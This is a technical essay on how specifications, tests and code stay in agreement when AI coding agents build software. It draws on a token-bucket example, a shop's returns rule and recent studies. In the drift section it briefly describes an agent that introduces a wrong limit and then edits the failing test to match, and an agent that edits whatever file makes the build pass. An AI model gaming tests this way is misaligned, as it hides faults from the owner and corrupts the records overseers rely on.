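The algorithm's name and the types don't determine whether a new bucket starts full or empty, or whether fractions of a second count. They also don't determine what happens when a request needs more tokens than the bucket can hold, or when someone sets the server clock back. If each of these four questions had only two possible answers, the spec would permit 2⁴ = 16 behaviours.

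Both of these programs fit the description:

```python
class BucketA:
    def __init__(self):
        self.tokens = 5
        self.last = 0

    def allow(self, now, cost):
        elapsed = max(0, now - self.last)
        self.tokens = min(5, self.tokens + elapsed)
        self.last = max(self.last, now)
        if cost > self.tokens:
            return False
        self.tokens -= cost
        return True

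class BucketB:
    def __init__(self):
        self.tokens = 0
        self.last = 0

    def allow(self, now, cost):
        now = int(now)
        elapsed = max(0, now - self.last)
        self.tokens = min(5, self.tokens + elapsed)
        self.last = now
        cost = min(cost, 5)
        if cost > self.tokens:
            return False
        self.tokens -= cost
        return True
```

They disagree on four of the following seven requests.

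| Step | Clock (seconds) | Cost | Bucket A | Bucket B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Allows, 2 left | Refuses, 0 left |
| 2 | 10.5 | 5 | Allows, 0 left | Allows, 0 left |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | Refuses, 0.5 left | Allows, 0 left |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | Refuses, 5 left | Allows, 0 left |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | Allows, 0 left | Allows, 0 left |
| 6 | 20 (clock set back) | 1 | Refuses, 0 left | Refuses, 0 left |
| 7 | 22 | 1 | Refuses, 0 left | Allows, 1 left |

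At step 1, A starts full and B starts empty. At step 3, A has counted half a second since the last request, while B adds a token whenever the clock reaches a new whole second. At step 4, A refuses a request for eight tokens, but B deducts the five it has and allows the request. At step 7, A adds nothing until the clock passes 30 again, while B counts from the new time.

Suppose exporting a year's orders requires eight tokens. With A, a customer can never export them, however long they wait, while B allows the export whenever the bucket is full. A tester would see no difference between the programs if they let the bucket fill first, used whole seconds, tried only requests requiring one to five tokens and never set the clock back.

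### Whether a complete specification is code

The owner could close these gaps by adding sentences to the spec. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a spec precise enough to reliably generate a working program ends up very like code. Her main example is OpenAI's spec for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published the spec and invited people to have an agent build Symphony from it in any language. The spec lists database fields, gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying, and includes the start-up routine in pseudocode.

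Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from this spec. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a test ticket that asked for a new blank repository.

Dijkstra (1979) made an earlier version of the argument in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He doubted that programming would become easier if machines accepted instructions in ordinary language, because a change in how people and machines communicate can increase the work on both sides. He valued formal notation because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary language. For example, a programmer writing the shop's returns rule in code must choose between `<` and `<=`.

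Brooker (2025) replies to such arguments that almost all programs already begin as requirements in ordinary language, which are often fuzzy and incomplete. This is true, but programmers normally settle the questions those requirements leave open while writing the code, so a team that deletes the code loses the answers.

Gonzalez's evidence is less conclusive than her essay's title suggests. The Symphony spec is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, so it must leave out much of what is in the code. The Haskell version may have failed because the spec left too much open, or because Claude made mistakes where the spec was clear. One attempt in one language isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

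Her other example is the data format YAML, which has a very detailed spec and conformance tests. Most YAML implementations still don't fully conform to the spec. Failing to follow a detailed spec is a different problem from underspecification.

More detail may not solve that problem. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) studied a long spec for moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Language models followed one rule 23% of the time when it was in a closing paragraph, 42% when the same words were in the main decision table, and 34% when the rule appeared twice.

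Being precise takes a lot of work in formal logic too. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete formal spec for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

### When the remaining choices are harmless

A useful spec doesn't have to define every behaviour, which is the best reply to Gonzalez. It is detailed enough if the owner would be happy with any program that satisfies it. For example, "List the orders by date" is much shorter than the code for sorting, and the owner doesn't care which sorting method the program uses.

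By this standard, the owner may need to add only two sentences to the rate limiter's spec: "New customers start with a full bucket. A request that costs more than five tokens goes through when the bucket is full, and empties it." Neither program above satisfies both. The owner can probably leave the half-seconds and the clock to the agent, since customers will hardly notice a slightly longer wait.

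How much a spec can leave out depends on the kind of code. For the returns rule, "up to and including the thirtieth day" states the same decision as `days_since_purchase <= 30`, and the spec is no shorter than the code. Gonzalez's objection is therefore strongest for code that handles prices, taxes and deadlines, because much of it consists of decisions that somebody cares about. The objection is much weaker for sorting, storage and page layout code, where many different programs would work equally well.

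A choice that looks harmless in one program can also matter when other programs interact with it. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compared two independently built programs for mobile networks, OAI and srsRAN. The standard has no rule for a message about a session that isn't active. When such a message arrives, OAI frees a single session, while srsRAN disconnects the device. An attacker who could inject the message could therefore turn a routine operation into a full disconnection, but only on srsRAN.

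Even a small correction to a spec can be hard to check if people build many programs from it. In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) discusses whenwords, a library he released as a spec without code. A new line that fixes a bug in the Elixir version might break the Ruby or Python version, or help Claude but not another agent. With four agents and 20 languages, there would be 80 combinations to test. The shop needs only one working program, so it can avoid most of this testing by keeping the code it has.

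### Users who depend on unspecified behaviour

Suppose the shop's spec requires the program to list orders by date but doesn't specify a sequence for orders from the same day. The current program happens to list those by order number. The shop's accountant has a spreadsheet that pairs this list, row by row, with the payment company's report, which is sorted the same way. If an agent rebuilds the program and same-day orders come out in a different sequence, the new program still satisfies the spec, but the spreadsheet matches payments to the wrong orders.

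Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. If a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each behaviour that users can observe, whatever the documentation promises. This includes its speed, since other programs may work only if it responds quickly. Wright noticed this while working on widely used code at Google, where even simple changes caused failures in distant systems. A small shop has far fewer hidden dependencies, but even one spreadsheet that relies on undocumented behaviour can break when the code is rebuilt.

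In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, an article republished by O'Reilly, Eisele argues that the deployed code establishes what a system does. He writes that even a mistake can become "an observed contract" once the program has behaved the same way for three years. He advises teams to start a change from the code and evidence from production, because a summary in ordinary language cannot accurately reflect what the program does.

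This is a good reason to study a running program before replacing it, but people can depend on behaviour the owner never wanted. Suppose the shop's accounting software closes each sale on day 30 because the website has never accepted a return that late. If the owner wants returns on day 30 to go through, the website is wrong, but correcting it will break the accounts. The owner needs to know about both problems before choosing what to change.

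Eisele's own advice for older systems allows for this. He recommends preserving lasting business rules, checking behaviour whose purpose is unclear and removing confirmed defects. He also accepts that reading code can't reveal everything, such as why one export runs every night for only one customer.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same real requests would show that the sequence of same-day orders had changed, but it would not reveal the spreadsheet, so someone would still have to ask who uses the list.

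### Why agreement between rebuilds can mislead

Another way to look for gaps is to have several agents build the same spec and see where their programs differ. *Jas* (2026) describes five implementations of one program built from the same 890 lines of specification. The spec left out when the program should add a colour to the list of recently used ones. Two versions added every shade the user passed while dragging a slider, which filled the list with near-identical colours. The developers noticed the difference and clarified the spec.

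This works only if the agents interpret the gap differently. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether they do. One of their tasks asks for the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, every time. The intended answer was the largest whole number, but the description didn't say so.

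Richter and Papadakis used three sets of short Python problems (MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench) in their original form and in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B each wrote up to ten programs per problem, which Richter and Papadakis ran on the same inputs. They called it semantic collapse if all of a model's programs for a problem gave the same results, and detrimental collapse if those programs also all failed the original tests.

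With the altered MBPP descriptions, all ten programs behaved identically on 50–73% of problems, and were both identical and wrong on 23–55%. Even with the original descriptions, all ten were identical and wrong on about 3% of HumanEval problems, 10–16% of MBPP problems and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench problems.

"Wrong" here means different from what the original author wanted. We can't expect a model to guess a requirement that was removed from the description, so the high error rates are partly a result of the design. More importantly, the models' agreement gave no sign that anything was missing. The altered descriptions did less damage on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, where example inputs and outputs partly make up for the missing information. This supports putting boundary cases in a spec, as in the shop's returns entry.

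Ten samples can also miss an interpretation that a model sometimes produces. If the model produces a second interpretation one time in ten, all ten samples will still follow the first about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 identical samples to be 95% confident that the chance of another interpretation is below 1%. For the 378 MBPP problems, this would cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the samples would show only that the model interprets the description consistently, and the owner might still interpret it differently.

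Disagreement is still useful, because the altered descriptions made the models less consistent on average. A team that finds two readings has therefore probably found a real question. The study tested models from 2025 on small problems, and current agents that can inspect a whole repository may behave differently.

Different models can also make the same choices. The teaching slides *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, from the University of Texas at Austin, report a small test with a token-bucket spec more detailed than the one above. The spec included the rules that buckets start full and that refused requests use no tokens. Six agents running four models each implemented it. All six programs allowed a request for zero tokens, and five allowed a request for −1. Five of the programs returned a time to wait before retrying when a request needed ten tokens and the bucket could hold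 only five, although that request could never succeed.

The instructor wanted the limiter to reject zero and negative costs, but the spec didn't include this requirement, and neither program above rejects them. In both, a request with a cost of −5 refills an empty bucket, so comparing the two programs would not have revealed the problem.

To measure how much agreement comes from shared habits, Grynets and colleagues had three models convert 75 pieces of database code with and without the spec. The models agreed 83.1% of the time without it and 83.8% with it, so most of the agreement seems to have come from what the models already knew or from the original code. The results varied a lot between runs, so the spec could have had a modest effect on agreement that the study missed. The spec did raise the share of output that loaded without errors, from 72.0% to 97.3%.

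Failed rebuilds can also look alike. In the AfterVibe experiment at Meta, Paltenghi and Chandra had agents rebuild each change three times from the same spec and compared the resulting code on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pair of rebuilds from the same spec | Average similarity of the code |
|---|---|
| Both passed | 0.888 |
| Both failed | 0.856 |
| One passed and one failed | 0.835 |

Unrelated changes scored only 0.180 on a slightly different version of the measure. Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that a spec with a gap leads agents to the same incorrect solution. This fits with semantic collapse, but the evidence is indirect because the measure compares text, and a program that uses `<` for the returns rule has almost the same text as one that uses `<=`. Pairs in which only one rebuild passed were nearly as similar as pairs in which both failed, so two failed rebuilds could share most of their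 code and still contain different mistakes. Similarity between two rebuilds is therefore poor evidence that either is correct.

### Asking before building

A method that asks the user a question only when an agent's drafts disagree will miss gaps that the agent fills the same way in every draft. Richter and Papadakis simulated this method with GPT-4.1 mini and a second model that played the user. Asking questions raised the success rate on the ambiguous MBPP problems from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% for the original descriptions. But on 11–50% of the altered problems, depending on the set, the model gave a wrong answer without asking a question.

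Current agents can do much better when told to look for missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and can question a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It then writes the software without further help. The table shows how many tasks passed every test for the two models that were also tested without a client and with the full requirements.

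| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Request and project files only | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to the agent's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

By asking questions, the agents closed more than half of the gap between working from an incomplete request and working from a complete one. But they often stopped asking too early. Across the nine models tested, they got complete answers about only 34–54% of the hidden requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, passing 67% of the tasks.

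The client was also unusually helpful. It had the full requirements, and a separate supervisor agent checked its replies before the coding agent saw them. A real owner may misunderstand a question, for example by answering "30 days" when asked about the last day.

Agents do much worse when they have to notice on their own that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated person. On software tasks, four models from early 2026 solved 67–85% with full information but only 1–9% when they had to decide what to ask. The models found 24–36% of the gaps.

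The low success rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only about 1.5% of the time. But only 26–57% of the agents' questions on software tasks were about something that was missing.

The timing of an agent's questions also matters. In SWE-Clar, both models did worse when they could alternate between asking and coding than when they asked everything first. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Asking before looking at the project also works poorly. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. An agent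 should probably inspect the project first, then ask its questions, and then start writing code.

How often agents ask the user questions depends on the model and the software it runs in. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for managing servers and other infrastructure. Claude Haiku asked the user in 38–45% of runs, depending on the software, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that how often agents asked varied more between the software than between the models. A team can therefore get the same model to ask more questions by running it in software that makes asking easy.

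The Texas slides suggest having the agent list the cases before it writes any code. The agent reads the existing code, its callers and its tests, then makes a table with a row for each kind of normal, boundary or invalid input. Each row lists the possible results and their risks, and a person makes the choices that would affect callers. This could reveal that nobody has decided what happens to a negative cost or a return on day 30, even if every draft handles them the same way. The agent then records the approved choices as numbered rules and writes at least one test for each. The slides include no measurements of how well this works.

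## Keeping specification, tests and code in agreement

A team that commits a specification has three records of what its program should do: the spec, the tests and the code. Drift is growing disagreement between them, and it starts when someone changes one record without updating the others. A conflict between records shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

### How drift starts

Suppose the shop's spec, tests and code all set a return period of 30 days. The table shows three ways they could later disagree.

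| What happens | Spec | Tests | Code | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotfix: the supplier shortens its own limit, and the owner has a developer cut the period in the code and tests that evening | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Changed requirement: the owner edits the spec, and nobody changes the rest | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Agent's edit: an agent tidying the code copies in the wrong limit, then changes the failing test to match | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

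The hotfix and the agent's mistake leave the specification, tests and code in the same state, but the owner wants a return period of 20 days after the hotfix and 30 days after the agent's mistake. Following the majority of the three records gives the right answer only for the hotfix. Following the latest edit gives the right answer for both the hotfix and the changed requirement, but not for the agent's mistake. A maintainer needs to know who last decided the return period, which a commit message such as "owner cut returns to 20 days" would show.

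Agents may be especially likely to neglect a spec. Eisele writes that most agents he works with gradually give less weight to a natural-language spec, follow the code instead, and eventually fail to update the spec.

In *Spec-Driven Development*, a podcast episode from October, Eisele (2026) describes a requirement that changed while he was working on a shopping-cart policy with IBM's coding agent Bob. The design changed from 30 days to 90, but the code still used 30 and the old tests still passed. Teams use requirement IDs to link each requirement to the tests that cover it, so that a tool can report any requirement without a test. In this case every ID was still linked, but the new decision "hadn't reached the assertions".

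The tests passed because they compare the code's results with expected results written into the tests, and both were still based on 30 days. Editing the design document changes neither, so it can't make such a test fail.

A simple tool could have caught this by flagging the linked tests when someone edited the requirement, until somebody changed them or confirmed that they still applied. It would also flag them when someone only corrected a typo, so people might learn to dismiss the warnings. A stronger check would have a model write new tests from the edited requirement without seeing the code. A test at 60 days would fail on code that still used 30.

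### Three ways to keep a spec current

Traditionally, people maintain the spec themselves. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* says developers should change the spec first and then the code, but calls this the discipline that is "hardest to sustain in practice". A developer fixing an urgent fault, for example, might skip updating the spec to save time.

In *What spec-driven development gets wrong*, Wattenberger (2026) argues that people will never reliably keep documents up to date, because updating them is invisible work that competes with everything else they have to do. She wants agents to do it instead. Wattenberger leads Intent, a product at Augment Code, which sells coding tools, and her article includes no measurements.

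In Intent, an agent drafts a spec, and the user edits and approves it before other agents start work. Those agents then record in the spec what they found and changed. In Wattenberger's example, a user asks for a dark mode switch, and an agent finds that the program already has a component for managing themes. The agent uses that component and notes this in the spec.

There is a good case for having the agent update the spec, because it is already at work when the plan turns out to be wrong and can write the update in seconds. Wattenberger also points out that an outdated spec does more damage when agents read it, since they may confidently carry out a plan that no longer fits. After the shop's hotfix, an agent that changed the spec from 30 days to 20 would be doing what the owner needed.

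But the same update after the agent's mistake would record the mistake as intended behavior. The specification, tests and code would all give 20 days, and the 30 days the owner wanted would remain only in the repository's history. This is worse than drift, because a maintainer comparing the three would no longer find a conflict to ask about.

Wattenberger sees it as an advantage that the updated spec describes what the agents built rather than what anyone had planned. That is fine for the theme component, since the user probably doesn't care which one the agent used, but not for the return period. A team could let agents freely update notes on how the program works, but require the owner's approval for any change to a rule, with the old and new values shown side by side. Intent's users do review updates, but a changed number is easy to miss in a long list of technical notes.

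The third remedy is an automatic check that blocks a change when the records disagree. InfoQ's *Spec Driven Development* lists several kinds, including schema validation, which checks the structure of data, and contract tests, which check that two programs can still communicate. For the shop, such checks could confirm that the returns service still responds with "accepted" or "refused". But the response has the same structure whether the limit is 20 days or 30, so these checks wouldn't detect the changed limit.

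Teams can also keep fewer records that can drift from the code. Eisele recommends writing a short "change brief" for each change and deleting most of it after release. Lasting rules would go into tests, database constraints, access policies and other files that a team already has to keep working, because people are more likely to notice a failed schema check than an outdated paragraph in a design folder. He would still keep a few short decision records for reasons that can't be recorded elsewhere, and the supplier's 45-day limit would be one of them.

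Bobcat, a testing tool for Microsoft's .NET platform, generates readable specifications from a project's existing tests, without a separate copy to keep in agreement, as its developer explains in *Introducing Bobcat* (Miller, 2026). The specification and the tests can't disagree, but a mistake in a test also appears in the specification. If an agent had written a test that enforced the fault on day 30, Bobcat would generate a specification in which the shop refuses returns that day. The owner is more likely to notice this in a plain sentence than in test code.

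An article from NLJUG, the Dutch Java user group, sets a more modest goal, to "make divergence visible and convergence cheap". It recommends keeping the spec close to the code, where developers and agents will come across it. This seems realistic. A check that blocks a change forces someone to resolve the conflict, but an agent told to get the build passing may just edit whichever file is easiest to change.

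### Finding conflicts between requirements

Two rules in a spec can also conflict. Suppose the owner adds "sale goods may be returned within 14 days" to a spec that allows 30 days for all goods. The owner has to say whether the new rule is an exception to the old one or replaces it.

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for conflicts with other requirements when a user adds or changes one. A language model first extracts the people, objects and ideas that each requirement mentions and links them in a graph. When the user makes a change, the tool uses the graph to select the requirements most likely to be relevant. A model then labels each one as a direct conflict, an ambiguous case or no conflict.

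The researchers tested it on two game design documents, an investment assistant's notes about a fictional student, and a set of rules for a coding agent. Each list had 30 to 65 items. They prepared 78 changes and decided by hand which items each change conflicted with. Most changes conflicted with only a few items.

The paper compares Semantic Commit with two other methods. One gave a model the whole list and asked it to classify every item. The other, based on an editing tool called InkSync, had the model go straight to proposing edits. Semantic Commit's recall, the share of real conflicts it found, was 1.6 times that of the whole-list method and 2.2 times that of the InkSync method. The whole-list method's precision, the share of flagged items that really conflicted, was 1.6 times that of Semantic Commit.

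All three methods had similar accuracy, but accuracy means little here because a typical change conflicted with only three of the 65 coding rules. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about 62 of the 65, or 95%.

Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed conflict does. In pilot studies, users considered missed conflicts catastrophic but could dismiss false alarms with a quick look. The same is probably true of the returns rule, since reading three irrelevant warnings takes the owner less time than dealing with one angry customer.

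Twelve people then used both Semantic Commit and ChatGPT Canvas, a document editor with a chat window. With each tool, they added three pieces of information to a list of 30 items. When using Semantic Commit, half of them always checked for conflicts before letting the tool change anything. Participants felt more in control with Semantic Commit than with Canvas and didn't report a significantly higher workload.

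Canvas found none of the conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of those the participant accepted the result without checking further. Participants made 36 updates with Canvas, so if each case was one update, it missed every conflict in half of the updates. It also replaced or heavily rewrote the document on eight occasions.

Both tools used GPT-4o or similar models, and current models would probably miss fewer conflicts. The finding about users may still hold with newer models. When a tool searches for conflicts and rewrites the text in one step, users can easily accept the rewrite without knowing which conflicts the tool missed. Semantic Commit also compares requirements only with each other, so it wouldn't detect that the shop's code conflicts with all of them.

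### From tests to proofs

A computer can do more of the checking when requirements are written in a formal language. Lahiri orders formal specifications by how much of a program's behaviour they cover.

- Tests give the expected output for particular inputs.
- Code contracts are conditions that a program checks while it runs. A precondition must be true before a function starts, and a postcondition must be true when it finishes.
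- Logical contracts can make statements about all possible inputs. Developers write them in languages such as Dafny, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them.
- Domain-specific languages are small languages for one kind of task. A specification in one of them can be complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it automatically.

The last kind of spec largely solves the problem of drift between spec and code, because a tool regenerates the code whenever the spec changes, without guesswork. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which uses language models to turn descriptions of network data formats into such specs. A conventional tool then generates provably correct code for reading the data. 3DGen has covered 20 standard formats. However, most software has no specification language of this kind, and the step from description to spec can still go wrong.

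A logical contract for the shop's function could look like this, with the contract in comments:

```python
def can_return(days):
    # requires: days is a whole number and days >= 0
    # ensures:  result == (days <= 30)
    return days < 30
```

A verifier looks for an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Here the only such input is 30, because it is the only whole number for which `days < 30` and `days <= 30` give different answers. The verifier therefore rejects the function and can report day 30 as a counterexample. If the code used `<=`, no such input would exist, and the verifier would have a proof that covers every allowed input. A test suite could miss the fault if nobody thought to test day 30.

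Now suppose an agent wrote the contract after reading the code, and also used `days < 30`. The proof would succeed even though the shop would still turn customers away on day 30, because the proof checks the code only against the contract, not against what the owner wanted.

### A sorting contract that an empty list satisfies

Contracts can also be too weak. A natural postcondition for a sorting function is that each item in the result is no larger than the next:

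```python
def ascending(result):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

An empty list satisfies this, because it has no neighbouring items that could be in the wrong order. A function that threw away its input and always returned an empty list would therefore meet the contract. Requiring the result to have the same length as the input isn't enough, since the function could return a list of zeros. The result must contain the same items the same number of times:

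```python
from collections import Counter

def correctly_sorted(original, result):
    return ascending(result) and Counter(original) == Counter(result)
```

Such gaps are easy to overlook. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element. An empty list satisfied it, although expert reviewers had rated the contract "strong".

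An automatic method found the gap by scoring specs on two properties. A spec is sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects wrong ones. The method takes a test with a known correct output and checks that the spec accepts that output. It then changes the output in various ways and measures how often the spec rejects the result. The table applies this to sorting the list 3, 1, 3.

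| Output | Ascending only | Ascending, same length | Ascending, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0, 0, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

All three versions are sound on this test, but they reject one, three and four of the four wrong outputs.

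The repaired contract allows only one result for a list of whole numbers. For the shop's list of orders, it would still allow orders from the same day to appear in any sequence, so it wouldn't protect the accountant's spreadsheet.

The scores also depend on the tests. If a test wrongly expects the shop to refuse a return on day 30, a contract with `days < 30` will look sound and complete. The owner therefore still has to judge the contract.

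### What a proof leaves open

Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, tried several formal tools on a small inventory program that must never let stock become negative. A deliberately faulty version checks that an item is in stock and then subtracts one. If two customers reserve the last item at the same moment, both can pass the check before either subtraction happens, and the stock falls to −1. A model checker, which explores every order of events in a small model of the program, found this sequence. A separate proof confirmed the arithmetic.

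A program that refused every reservation would also keep the stock from becoming negative. Eisele therefore had to add that customers can reserve available stock, that each reservation uses one item and that two customers can't both get the last one. Neither the model checker nor the proof established that the Java code matched the formal definitions. An agent had written the code, the model and the theorem, so all three could contain the same misunderstanding.

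AI is making this kind of work take much less effort. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to write a formal version of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions like the one in the inventory program. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that the hard part is now choosing the right specification. They work for a company that sells verification services, so the argument suits their business, but the sorting and inventory examples support it.

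Hillel Wayne teaches and promotes TLA+, the language of Eisele's model, but warns against expecting it to solve the problems of agent-written software. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) points out that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

Whether a contract is worth the effort depends on the code. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker (2026) describes a library that stops two programs from changing the same data at once. He relied on careful design and automatic checks and didn't read any of the implementation. The library took about three hours of his time and a day of work by Amazon's agent Kiro. He predicts that the new library will have fewer bugs for its size than anything he has written in 30 years. He wouldn't set the same standard for most business logic.

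### Asking users about examples

Most owners can't read a logical contract, but they can say whether an example is right. TiCoder asks users about inputs on which candidate programs disagree and turns their answers into tests. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, which shows that the result shouldn't contain duplicates, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them.

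In a small 2024 study, TiCoder roughly doubled developers' rate of correct judgements and significantly reduced their mental workload. Today's models write better code, so the benefit may now be smaller or concentrated on harder questions. The examples developers approved remained as regression tests, which may matter more for preventing drift. If the shop's owner confirms that a return on day 30 should go through, an agent that later breaks the rule will see a failing test that the owner approved.

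For larger programs, the number of questions becomes a problem. Lahiri suggests asking about the rules that would prevent the most bugs and about class invariants, which are conditions that must always hold for a whole unit of code. He writes that one good invariant can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions. A shop owner could easily confirm an invariant such as "stock is never negative".

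### Changing a large system through its specification

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a specification can guide a series of changes to a whole operating system. This is a hard test because changing one part of the system, such as how it allocates memory, can affect another, such as how it starts programs.

OSFoundry's specs are structured text, not proofs. They divide the system into modules and state what each module relies on from the others and what it guarantees to them. A developer changes the system with a "specification patch". If the patch alters a guarantee, OSFoundry also updates the modules that depend on it and leaves the specs of unrelated modules unchanged. Separate agents write the spec, implement it, review the code and make corrections.

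OSFoundry generated a complete operating system from about 8,000 lines of specification. The system started up and passed all 70 of its functional tests. Zhang and colleagues then used patches to add a graphical interface and three performance improvements, which made the system up to 4.41 times as fast. One patch changed how the system allocates memory. The original contract only required it to return a free page. A single shared list can do that, but processors then have to wait for each other. The patch required a separate list for each processor and left the contract with the rest of the system unchanged.

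On 11 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. If accuracy means the share of bugs fixed, OSFoundry could have fixed nine and Codex five, and part of that difference might be luck. OSFoundry also had specialised agents and a store of knowledge about operating systems, so this comparison doesn't show how much the specs helped.

The results are good evidence that agents can extend a large system by changing its spec first. But these patches added features or improved speed, whereas the cart policy needed a new rule that contradicted an old one, which also meant changing every test of the old rule.

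When a test run or a review exposes a mismatch, OSFoundry's agents may correct the code, the spec or both. That choice is much easier in an operating system, because a wrong decision about memory or locks will often cause a crash or a failed test. But a shop's software runs equally well with a 20-day or a 30-day return period, so an agent that finds one number in the spec and the other in the code still has to ask the owner which is right.
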